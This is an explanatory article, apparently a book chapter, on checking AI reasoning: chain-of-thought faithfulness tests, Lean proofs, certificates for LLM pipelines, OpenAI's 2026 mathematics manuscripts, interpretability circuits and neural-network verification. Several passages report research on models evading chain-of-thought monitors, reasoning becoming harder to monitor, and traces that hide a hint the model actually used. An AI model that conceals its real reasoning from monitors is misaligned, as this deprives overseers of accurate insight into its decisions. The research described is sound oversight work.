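Hint tests may exaggerate the problem, because a model does not need a trace to use a hint. It can copy the professor's answer without any intermediate steps. A long calculation does require a trace, because a model computes each token with a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can perform in sequence. To go further, it has to write down an intermediate result and read it back.

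In 2025, Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind built on this in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, which distinguishes traces that rationalize an answer from traces that carry out the computation. The same year, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, repeated the hint test with hints that took several steps to decode, and the models nearly always wrote the decoding down.

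This is a good reason to keep reading traces, and an examiner can test whether it applies to a given task. If a model's accuracy falls sharply when it is not allowed to write any steps, then some of the work must pass through the text. But this does not show which steps matter, or that the words carry their usual meaning. A model might also need the trace for its arithmetic and still choose its method based on a hint that it never mentions.

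The argument also depends on the version of the model, because a more capable one may do more reasoning without writing it down. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor. Evidence that an older model's traces were informative therefore cannot replace a test of the new one.

### From a trace to a proof

Checking validity avoids these difficulties, since it makes no difference how the model came to write the steps. The contrapositive form of the rain question has the premises "if the ground is not wet, it does not rain" and "it rains". A model might write:

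1. Suppose the ground is not wet.
2. Then it does not rain.
3. But it rains.
4. So the ground is wet.

To check this formally, a person or a program first chooses symbols, such as R for "it rains" and W for "the ground is wet". The premises become ¬W → ¬R and R, where ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then". Step 1 is an assumption, step 2 is ¬R, step 3 repeats a premise, and step 4 is W.

A solver, a program that searches for ways to make a set of formulas true, can then test each step. To check whether W follows, it adds ¬W to the premises and looks for truth values that satisfy them all. The first premise and ¬W together imply ¬R, which contradicts the second premise, so no such values exist and W follows. In the invalid trace in the table, the premises are R → W and W, and the solver adds ¬R to test whether R follows. It finds that all three formulas hold when R is false and W is true,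 which is the sprinkler case and gives the reader a counterexample.

The solver has to test every step, not only the last. Otherwise a trace with nonsense in the middle could pass because its conclusion follows from the premises.

Solvers do well on problems with limited vocabularies. For mathematics, researchers more often use a proof assistant, such as Lean, a programming language in which one can state a theorem and write out its proof. A small program called the kernel checks the proof. The rain argument in Lean is:

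```
theorem ground_wet (R W : Prop)
    (h1 : ¬W → ¬R) (h2 : R) : W :=
  Classical.byContradiction (fun h => h1 h h2)
```

The first two lines state the theorem. R and W are propositions, h1 and h2 name the premises, and the W after the last colon is the conclusion. The third line is the proof. It assumes that the ground is not wet and calls this assumption h. Applying h1 to h gives ¬R, and applying that to h2 gives a contradiction, from which W follows.

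The last step requires classical logic, and Lean marks it as such. Without a classical axiom, the same premises prove only ¬¬W, that the ground is not not wet. The base form of the question needs no axiom, since its whole proof is `h1 h2`. Which logic a system should follow is therefore explicitly settled in each Lean proof.

A Lean file can also contain gaps, because an author can leave out a proof with the keyword `sorry` or add new axioms. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, therefore counts a certificate as valid only if the kernel accepts it and Lean lists no axioms for it except three standard ones and any that the author has declared by name.

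Everyday traces are harder to translate because they leave premises out. For example, "The ground is wet, so the match is off" omits the premise that matches aren't played on wet ground. VeriCoT, which Feng and colleagues published in 2025, translates each step into logic and looks for the missing premises in the source text, common knowledge and earlier steps. But a translator that may add any premise can make every step valid by adding "if the earlier steps are true, so is this one". The checker therefore has to list the added premises for a person to accept or reject.

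Another option is to leave the trace in ordinary language and ask a model to find the mistakes. This can be done with any text, but a model is not a sound verifier. Von Recum and colleagues had several models locate the first wrong step in faulty traces. OpenAI's o3 found it in 92 percent of traces about tracking shuffled objects and 91 percent of those about arithmetic, but in only 64 percent of those about sorting words, which are not difficult by human standards. The older GPT-4 found it in 62, 44 and 35 percent, respectively.

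*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* describes a method that breaks a written proof into blocks and verifies each one, without translating everything into a formal language. On a benchmark of hard proofs and on research papers with known errors, the method raised fewer false alarms than a model that judged the whole proof, for any given share of mistakes found. It can check proofs that nobody has formalized, but offers weaker assurance than a proof assistant's kernel.

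### What the formal proof is a proof of

Lean checks the proof of a formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the statement matches what people meant. Suppose a translator of the rain question mistakenly enters both R and ¬R as premises. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so Lean will accept a valid proof that the ground is wet and another that it is dry. Anyone who reads the three lines of Lean will notice the problem, but a research theorem may rest on hundreds of definitions. Reading the statement and its definitions is still usually much less work than reading the proof, and this is the main practical gain from formalization.

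A translation can also change the argument. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes two tasks that people often confuse. The first is to find a Lean proof of a theorem already stated correctly in Lean, using a written proof as a guide. The second is to translate a whole text so that its definitions, statements and arguments keep their meaning. Success at the first task shows that the theorem is true, but not that the written proof is correct.

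Their simplest example is the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, which is true because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof based on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the original expression is 1. They asked for this argument in Lean, and the model returned a correct Lean proof that used the right factorization. This certified the claim, but the written proof was still wrong. In a second example, the written proof was correct, but the model's Lean proof left out one of its main steps.

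The same thing can happen in serious research. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the announced proof, a smooth flow can break down in finite time. The company published a paper along with Lean code. One lemma in the paper bounds the size of a function and its first m derivatives by using the first m + 4 derivatives of another function, F. The closest theorem that Bastounis and colleagues found in the Lean code needs m + 5:

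paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here N⁻¹F is the function to be bounded, the subscripts count derivatives, and C and K are constants that do not depend on F. The Lean version proves a weaker result because it assumes control over one more derivative. It needs this assumption because its proof uses a different argument, which sums a different series. Bastounis and colleagues found another estimate, about pressure, whose bound and proof both differ from those in the paper.

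They do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* also describes the problem as unlikely to be fatal. It reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution, and that OpenAI suggests its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the mismatch hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it does matter to a mathematician who borrows the lemma as printed, because Lean has not checked that version.

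Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which no computer program can do in all cases. This worst-case result does not show that any particular translation is unreliable, and human readers face the same ambiguities. Still, a certificate for a written argument needs a check that the Lean code corresponds to it step by step, because the kernel does not check this.

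### Certificates for the software around a model

Most uses of language models involve no theorem. Businesses typically embed a model in a pipeline with other programs that fetch documents, score claims or carry out actions. Koomullil, of the company Ascendr, proposes leaving the model unverified and proving properties of the structured computations around it.

In his example, a clinical system splits a recommendation into separate claims and reports 95 percent support for it. One claim, that a patient's kidney function is within the range for a drug, contradicts the drug label the system itself retrieved. A score that counts only support does not show this contradiction. His certificate records evidence for and against each claim, and blocks the recommendation if the contradicted claims carry too much weight.

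Lean can check that the program applied this rule correctly, but not whether a label contradicts a claim, so the proof has to take that judgement as given. Koomullil calls such inputs oracles and names five that remain in his system: whether one text paraphrases another, whether evidence supports a claim, how to split an answer into claims, how confident to be in a step, and whether samples are independent. The translation gap remains in these judgements, where an auditor can see it.

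Koomullil tested parts of the scheme in small pilots:

| Certificate | Result |
|---|---|
| Contradicted claims | Caught all planted contradictions and wrongly blocked 6.4 percent of sound answers; a simpler similarity score that caught them all wrongly blocked 26.6 percent |
| Rewording of a query | Needed a condition that held for 20–30 percent of short adversarial queries and 98–100 percent of long paragraphs |
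| Actions of an AI agent | Blocked 67 percent of planted unsafe actions, against 28 percent for a list of forbidden patterns, with no false blocks |

The rewording test requires that edits which change a text's meaning move its numerical representation further than edits which preserve the meaning. The certificate is of little use where this condition fails, so its coverage depends heavily on the kind of text.

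These are early figures from a single author who works for a company in the field. He revised the hypotheses for the contradiction test before the final run, and he planted the contradictions himself. The result for agents is probably more instructive. Koomullil had set a target of 95 percent, and a third of the unsafe actions got through. Lean checked every condition correctly, but the written conditions did not cover those actions. Adding the missing clauses would help with the attacks in the test, though a new kind of attack might again satisfy every clause.

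### 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model

OpenAI's October 2026 release is a large example of an uncertified system producing answers that come with certificates. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced new results from an internal model that the public cannot use. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the release contains 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. A family can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs.

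About 42 percent of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) gives a figure of 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or 22 percent. The two figures are compatible: if each of the 372 families has one main result, 42 percent is about 156 results, close to the 162 reported.

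The rest lacked this protection, and a day after the release OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a wrong sign in one of them undermined an argument, and with it a construction that the other two depended on. The company also revised fourteen others, some to repair proofs or correct claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors, possibly serious ones, among the proofs that Lean has not checked.

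A reader does not need to trust the model to accept the results that do have a Lean proof. If the formal statement is the intended one, the theorem is true whether the model found the proof by reasoning or by chance. For the same reason, the proof is poor evidence about the model. Readers can learn little about the model from the proofs Lean accepted without knowing how many it rejected.

The release gives some idea of that number. OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems, so if each of the 372 families stands for one problem, they make up about 9 percent of the total. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems that the model failed to solve. A claim about the system would need to account for what the model wrote in those cases. A model that says it failed to solve 3,600 problems is very different from one that writes 3,600 confident but false proofs, and the published manuscripts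 could have come from either.

Outsiders also cannot test the faithfulness of the model's reasoning by planting a hint, editing a trace or posing an equivalent question. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI released abridged summaries of the reasoning for only ten families and withheld the prompts. The company says nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until other people can use the model and replicate the results.

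It is not entirely clear which system a certificate would have to name. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* acknowledges that the company's staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalize the proofs for ten earlier results, which OpenAI published in August 2026. The company took responsibility for their correctness and credited the arguments to the model. Those results were therefore the work of a model, a group of mathematicians and a proof checker, and a user who gets access to the model alone will have only part of that system.

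OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about the October release. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) notes that this consultation is not an endorsement of the proofs. The group has asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that the scientific community cannot use. If outsiders could use the model, they could measure how often it fails, which they cannot learn from any number of Lean proofs.

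## Evidence from inside the network

An examiner who has a model's weights can look for the mechanism behind its answers. To show that a network carries out a rule, researchers find a circuit that might implement it, then change the numbers inside that circuit during a run. They check whether the output changes as it should if the circuit implements the rule. Outsiders can do this with open-weight models, but not with commercial models whose weights are secret.

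### Copying numbers from one run into another

Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads, each of which selects earlier positions in the text and copies information from them. A component's activations are the numbers it produces during a run. In activation patching, a researcher copies activations from one run into another to find out which components matter.

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, applied the technique to syllogisms such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The next token should be C, and the tempting wrong answer is B. With invented numbers, the procedure is:

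1. Run the model on this prompt and subtract the score of B from the score of C. Suppose the difference is 2.
2. Replace the second B with D, so that C no longer follows, and run the model again. Suppose the difference is now −1.
3. Run the altered prompt once more, but give one head the activations it had in step 1. Suppose the difference rises to 1.4.

The head has restored

(1.4 − (−1)) / (2 − (−1)) = 0.8

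or 80 percent of the lost preference for C. A head that restores nothing may still matter, because it may work only in combination with another.

Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they also test whether it is necessary and sufficient. It is necessary if performance falls when they replace its activations with averages, and sufficient if performance holds up when they replace the activations of all the other heads instead.

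### From a part that matters to a step in a rule

Patching can show that a component matters without showing which step it carries out. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed causal abstraction, a theory that defines exactly what it means for a component to carry out a particular step. Researchers write down an algorithm and match each of its intermediate values to a part of the network. The algorithm describes the network if copying a part's activations from one run to another always has the same effect on the network's output as copying the matched value has on the algorithm's output.

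Suppose a network reports whether "(A or B) and C" is true. The proposed algorithm first computes V = "A or B" and then computes "V and C".

| Run | A | B | C | V | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | true | true | true |
| 2 | false | false | true | false | false |
| 3 | false | true | true | true | true |

Researchers suspect that a certain part of the network holds V. They copy its activations from run 2 into run 1, and the answer changes to "false", as it should if the network follows the algorithm. But the same would happen if the part held only A and another part held B. Copying from run 3 into run 1 distinguishes the two cases. V is true in both runs, so the answer should stay "true", but if the part holds only A, the network will combine a false A with a false B and answer "false". An examiner therefore needs to test interventions that should leave the answer unchanged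 as well as those that should change it.

### Circuits for syllogisms

Kim and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 345 million weights. In its early layers, some heads repeat the first premise, which favours the wrong answer, B. Other heads detect that B occurs twice, and a head in a middle layer then suppresses B. Later heads carry the remaining information to the end of the prompt, where C becomes the model's answer. Kim and colleagues call this error correction and point out that a human expert would apply a rule instead.

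The circuit was necessary and sufficient for syllogisms written with letters, and it remained so when the researchers replaced the letters with numbers or "all … are" with "each … is". But for syllogisms with false premises, such as "All pilots are people. All people are blond", the circuit was still necessary but no longer sufficient. Heads outside it, which seem to encode knowledge about the world, also affected the answer. This resembles the content effects that psychologists find in people.

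The researchers also tested the circuit on all 15 forms of syllogism that are valid without further assumptions. It was necessary and sufficient for the four forms on which the model was at least 60 percent accurate, including the original form, at 67 percent. Two of the other forms are particularly informative:

- No mammals are fish. All whales are mammals. Therefore, no whales are fish.
- No fish are mammals. All whales are mammals. Therefore, no whales are fish.

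"No mammals are fish" and "no fish are mammals" are logically equivalent, so the two arguments differ only in the order of two words. The model's accuracy was 59 percent on the first form and 8 percent on the second, so the circuit does not implement a rule about classes that holds regardless of wording.

The same kind of suppression appeared in other models with up to 1.5 billion weights, though in the Qwen models it happened at a different position in the text. In larger versions of GPT-2, more heads contributed, and in more complicated ways.

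### Circuits for "or" and "implies"

*A Implies B* (2024) examines larger models on problems such as this one:

- Two rules: "A or B" implies C, and D implies E.
- Three facts: A and D are true, but B is false.
- A question: is C true, false or undetermined?

The models had to write a short proof, which here begins with "A is true". The researchers focused on the proof's first token because choosing it already requires finding the right rule and the right fact. Changing the question from C to E changes the correct first token from A to D, so the two prompts are well suited to patching.

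Researchers found four groups of attention heads in Gemma-2-9B, a model with 9 billion weights. The first locates the rule the question is about, and the second moves this information to where the answer begins. The third attends to the relevant facts, and the fourth picks the token to write. Little of this happens until the model reaches the question.

To test whether 13 heads were sufficient, the researchers let them respond to the real question and fixed all the others at the activations they had for the alternative question. On a scale where 1 is the model's normal preference for the right token and −1 is an equally strong preference for the other token, the 13 heads scored 0.94. Leaving out the group that locates the rule lowered the score to −0.97, and leaving out the group that attends to the facts lowered it to 0.17.

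The 94 percent figure is a share of an average difference in scores, not of problems solved, and the model's proofs were right only about 83 percent of the time. The other heads had also processed the same rules and facts, since only the question differed. The experiment therefore shows that 13 heads can pass on information about the question, but not that they do all of the logical reasoning. Separate tests that swapped the truth values of the facts do support the third group's role.

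The circuit also may not handle "or" at all. The researchers tested the 9-billion-weight model only on problems with "or", because it did worse with "and". In the example, a procedure that finds the right rule and cites whichever of its facts is true would succeed without using the word "or". The 27-billion-weight version solved both kinds of problem with 86 percent accuracy, and it had further heads that responded strongly when "and" replaced "or". But the researchers analyzed that model only partially, because of the computing power a full analysis would take.

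A neat circuit doesn't indicate reliability either. *A Implies B* also describes three-layer networks, trained only on this task, that were almost perfectly accurate but mixed the steps together in ways that were harder to separate.

More recent work covers more models, but still only short problems. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports common mechanisms in four models from the Qwen3, Llama-3.1 and Mistral families, on problems that take one or two steps. It kept only cases of successful reasoning, about 75 percent for Qwen3 and 35 to 40 percent for the other families, but an auditor would be at least as interested in the failures. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) applies patching to reasoning traces to separate the heads that read a rule from those that select it.

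Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) say in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* that finding circuits is now largely automatic, but explaining them still takes a lot of human work. They had language models propose and test explanations for 84 partly artificial circuits. The explanations were often useful, but none of the four models was consistently the best.

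### Turning an explanation into a proof

All of these experiments test a sample of inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead uses an understanding of a network to prove how accurate it is over all its inputs.

The network has one layer with one attention head. It reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. On average, 151 copies trained from different random starting points were right on 99.92 percent of inputs.

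The head gives larger numbers more attention, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and then copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers has little effect. If the input is 7, 52, 10 and 50, the head gives about 92 percent of its attention to 52, 8 percent to 50 and almost none to the others.

A compact proof has two parts. The first is a program that takes the network's weights and calculates a number b. The second is a mathematical argument that, whatever the weights are, b is never higher than the network's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network then proves that

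accuracy ≥ b

The argument is short, so the length of the proof is essentially the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

The most obvious program runs the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs and counts the right answers. This requires no understanding of the network, but it quickly becomes impossible as inputs get longer or the vocabulary gets larger.

A shorter proof works because attention takes a weighted average. For example, if the network is right on (10, 10, 50, 30), (20, 20, 50, 30) and a few similar lists, it must also be right on (10, 20, 50, 30). The program therefore has to check only lists with at most three different numbers. It saves more work by assuming the worst possible order for each list. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power.

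Even shorter proofs use the fact that a number's size almost completely determines how much attention it gets. The program can then replace a 64 × 64 table of attention scores with a simple approximation and an upper limit on the error.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
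| Below cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Quadratic | 2 million | 28.3% | 8,000 |

The last column gives how many numbers are needed to describe the network's behaviour, given the proof's assumptions about its structure. Without those assumptions, the description is a table of 64 scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, or about 1.1 billion numbers. Each regularity that the researchers understand lets the program skip cases, so better understanding makes shorter proofs possible.

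All four rows cover the same networks, which are almost perfectly accurate. A bound of 70.2 percent is low because the program must use the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. The gap between the bound and the true accuracy therefore measures how good the explanation is. Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of the same kind, the bounds were higher for networks whose attention scores fitted the simple approximation more closely.

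Assuming the worst becomes a serious problem when errors can add up. Suppose 100 components each contribute an error of at most 0.01 to a score, and an answer changes if the total error exceeds 0.5. If the errors have random signs, their total will typically be about 0.1 or less, which is too small to change the answer. But a proof has to allow for all the errors having the same sign and adding up to as much as 1, unless someone knows why that does not happen.

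Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with their one-layer network. Three matrices determine most of the attention scores. Approximating their product worked well, but when the researchers approximated each matrix separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why errors cancel out. If so, proofs of this kind may never work for large language models, which have many layers. Researchers could perhaps settle for arguments about typical errors, but these would not be proofs.

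The researchers also confirmed that their approach worked on 604 other networks that took more or fewer numbers. Wu and colleagues later wrote compact proofs for small networks trained on group operations, which generalize arithmetic operations such as addition. The formal work below involves larger networks but proves narrower claims.

### Circuits with guarantees

The usual way to find a circuit is to remove one component after another, as long as the rest still behaves like the full network on some sample inputs. The result may stop matching the network as soon as an input changes slightly. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the sample with a verifier, and offer three guarantees:

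- **Input robustness.** The circuit's output stays within a set distance of the full network's output for every input in a region, such as all small changes to a given picture.
- **Patching robustness.** The circuit keeps matching the network whatever activations the removed components are given, as long as the full network could produce those activations on some input in a region.
- **Minimality.** The circuit contains no unnecessary components, in one of several senses. In a weak sense, no single component can go. In the strongest sense, no smaller circuit would do.

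The first guarantee concerns two networks, the circuit and the full network, so the verifier treats them as one larger network with a shared input. Athavale and colleagues use the same technique for pairs of inputs.

Hadad and colleagues tested the method on four image datasets and repeated the search 100 times for each. The table gives the results for input robustness. Circuit size is measured in neurons for the digits and in image filters for the rest.

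| Images | Ordinary circuits that were robust | Average size, ordinary | Average size, proved | Average time, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the proved circuits were robust, but this follows from the method, which removes a component only if the verifier confirms that the guarantee still holds. It is more informative that most ordinary circuits failed, although adding a few components would have fixed them. Ordinary circuits also did poorly on patching robustness, with 33 to 63 percent passing. The guarantees take much more computing time than the ordinary method, which took less than a second on average.

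These are small networks, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers cannot yet handle the largest models. A proof that 16 neurons match a network on pictures close to a given digit also does not explain how those neurons recognize the digit. Similarly, someone would still have to show that a logical circuit applies the rule.

### What "The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability" proves

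Individual neurons in a language model often respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Researchers therefore train a second network to imitate part of the model using units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. They label each feature according to the texts that activate it and read the labels as a description of what the model is doing. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) examines whether these replacement networks are faithful to the model.

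The title suggests a proof that interpretation is impossible, but the paper contains no such theorem. Its formal result concerns a method for checking one layer at a time. Let M be the part of a layer that the replacement network R imitates, and let S be a set of possible inputs to that layer. The method tries to prove that

for every h in S: |M(h) − R(h)| ≤ δ in every entry

where δ is the largest error allowed. The main proposition states that the method is sound and gives a limit on its computing time. Ladner and Althoff checked the steps they added in Lean, but the argument takes the soundness of the underlying verifier for granted.

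It also assumes that S is a box, meaning that each entry of h varies independently between two limits. In the experiments, Ladner and Althoff built each box from the activations for reworded sentences. They did not prove that the box contains everything the earlier layers could produce, so the results for single layers do not combine into a guarantee for the whole model. For one layer of GPT-2, the boxes they could handle were about five times too small for such a guarantee.

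The main results are for the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million weights. For an early layer, the method proved that the error was less than 1, but rewording a sentence can change the model's own activations by about as much. The proved error was larger in later layers. A direct search for bad inputs also found larger errors there, so the increase is not due only to a weakness in the verifier. Taking the verifier's bounds into account when training a replacement network reduced the proved error by about 90 percent. Even then, only two or three of the 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 for every input in the box.

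In a broader test of five model families, the researchers compared the 20 most active features before and after an attack that replaced a single word with a synonym. In the worst layer of GPT-2, one type of replacement network kept only about 8 or 9 of the 20. Other models did better, but all lost some features. Instability in GPT-2 itself may explain part of its result, since its next-word prediction changed for 21 percent of these rewordings.

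In the paper's opening example, features related to biology disappear from a request about how to "culture" a sample after a trivial change of wording. Ladner and Althoff explain in an appendix that they found the change by searching the space between the activations for real sentences. A point in that space need not correspond to any sentence a user could type. The example therefore shows that the labels can't be guaranteed throughout the region, but it doesn't show that swapping "someone" for "somebody" would fool an auditor.

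### Several circuits for the same behaviour

Even a circuit that passes every test may not be the only one. Hadad and colleagues give a small example with two inputs, x and y, which are each 0 or 1. Six components compute the following values:

y, x, x, x ⊕ y, x ⊕ y, 0

The symbol ⊕ means "exactly one of the two is 1". Combining all six values with ⊕ gives y, because each repeated value cancels out. The first component alone also gives y, and so do the second and fourth together, since x ⊕ (x ⊕ y) = y. These two circuits share no components, yet both match the full network on every input, and neither contains an unnecessary component.

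The smaller circuit gives a misleading account of how the network works. Its single component correctly summarizes what the network computes, but the network depends on all six components. If a researcher flips the value of any one of them, the final output flips too.

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) discusses two research groups that studied the same model on a mathematical task and reached explanations that both seemed valid but contradicted each other. Similarly, Ladner and Althoff note that two replacement networks trained on the same model and data can learn different features.

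Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose criteria for choosing between rival explanations. A good explanation should be simple, make predictions that could turn out false, and be hard to adjust when they do. The two authors consider compact proofs promising because such proofs reward several of these qualities together. Jaburi wrote part of a proof for Gross and colleagues and so is not a neutral judge, but the reasoning is sound. An explanation that leaves out something important will give a weak bound, however convincing it sounds. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful bound from either of the two rival explanations and had to develop a more complete explanation.

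Non-uniqueness does not weaken a claim about accuracy. If one proof shows that a network is right at least 70 percent of the time and another shows at least 95 percent, both are correct, and a user can rely on the higher figure. But non-uniqueness is a serious problem for the claim that a model uses one inference procedure for every subject. A circuit that is sufficient for questions about the weather does not rule out a second circuit that handles contracts and could give different answers. An examiner would have to test the circuit on both subjects and also show that nothing outside it can change the answer. GPT-2 Medium fails the second test on syllogisms with false premises.

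## What formal verification proves about a trained network

A proof about a network's outputs can be easier than one about its circuits because it does not have to explain how the network works. A formal verifier calculates limits on the network's outputs for all inputs in a given region, then checks that every output within those limits meets the required condition.

### A proof by hand

Most networks that researchers verify contain a simple function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Take a network with two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and one output:

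y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

The claim to prove is that y never exceeds 1.

The simplest method, interval bounds, tracks the smallest and largest values each quantity can take. Since a − b lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(a − b) lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of ReLU(b − a), so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the claim, because the calculation allows both terms to reach 1 together, even though a − b and b − a can't both be positive.

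Splitting the region into two cases solves the problem. If a is at least b, the second term is 0 and y = a − b, which is at most 1. If a is less than b, the first term is 0 and y = b − a, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the claim holds for all of them.

Linear bounds keep more information than intervals because they record how each quantity depends on the inputs. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends, which is (z + 1)/2. So

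y ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2 = 1

Here, partly by luck, a and b cancel out, and the claim follows without any splitting. Suppose a further layer computes m = (a + b + y)/2, which is the larger of a and b and therefore never exceeds 1. Interval bounds give m ≤ 2. Linear bounds give m ≤ (a + b + 1)/2, which can be as high as 1.5. Only splitting proves the limit of 1. If a is at least b, then m = (a + b + a − b)/2 = a, and otherwise m = b.

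### Linear bounds and branching together

The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, combines linear bounds with splitting, a combination known as branch and bound. In outline, it works like this:

1. It passes linear bounds through all the layers to get limits on the output.
2. If the limits are too loose, it adjusts the lines. For a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative, any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. The program searches for the values of α that give the tightest limits on the output.
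3. If that is still not enough, it splits the problem in two, for example by the sign of one ReLU's input, and calculates new bounds for each half.
4. It discards every case in which the claim is now proved and splits the others again, until no cases remain or time runs out.

Each split supplies a new fact, and the bounds have to use it. In the half where a is at least b, the quantity b − a can't be positive, but the ranges of a and b on their own still allow it to reach 1. The program can add any positive multiple β of a − b, because in this half a − b is never negative:

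b − a ≤ b − a + β(a − b)

With β = 1, the right-hand side is 0, which is the correct limit. The program searches for good values of β as well.

Each split can double the number of cases, so much of the engineering aims to keep that number down. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's addition that year, which removes parts of a region where the claim already holds. The team reports that it cut total running time by more than half on one kind of control problem.

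### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The annual competition, VNN-COMP, gives all the tools the same problems, called instances. Each instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 3,618 instances. The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, settled 3,409 (94 percent), proving the claim in 2,073 and finding a counterexample in 1,336.

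Some of its results were:

| Networks | Parameters | Claim | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Label survives changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Networks for databases and video streaming | 33,000 to 37 million | Errors stay within limits; larger inputs give larger outputs | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Label survives changes of up to 1/255 in every pixel value | 123 | 0 | 77 |
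| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | Ten safety requirements | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Label survives rewording | 418 | 662 | 0 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 was the largest network in the competition, and the verifier proved every claim about it. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but they classify small pictures using attention, which is much harder to bound than ReLU. Language models also rely on attention. The benchmark's designers made the transformers easier to verify by using only two or three layers and replacing one standard operation with a simpler one. The changes to the pictures are also tiny, since 1/255 is one step on the usual brightness scale. However, the designers removed pictures that a basic method could verify, so the verifier would have done better on an ordinary sample.

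The sentence classifiers are the most relevant to language. One is meant to recognize when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other concerns medical questions. The benchmark's designers altered a sentence by changing characters or words, or by having a language model rephrase it. A separate language model converted each version into a list of 30 numbers. The designers then drew the smallest box containing all the versions and asked whether the classifier gives every point in it the right label.

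Such a proof covers the small classifier and the box, but not the model that turned the sentences into numbers. A rewording that nobody thought of could fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. The 662 refutations have the opposite problem, because a point in the box that gets the wrong label need not correspond to any sentence. Ladner and Althoff's box around the activations for reworded sentences had the same weakness.

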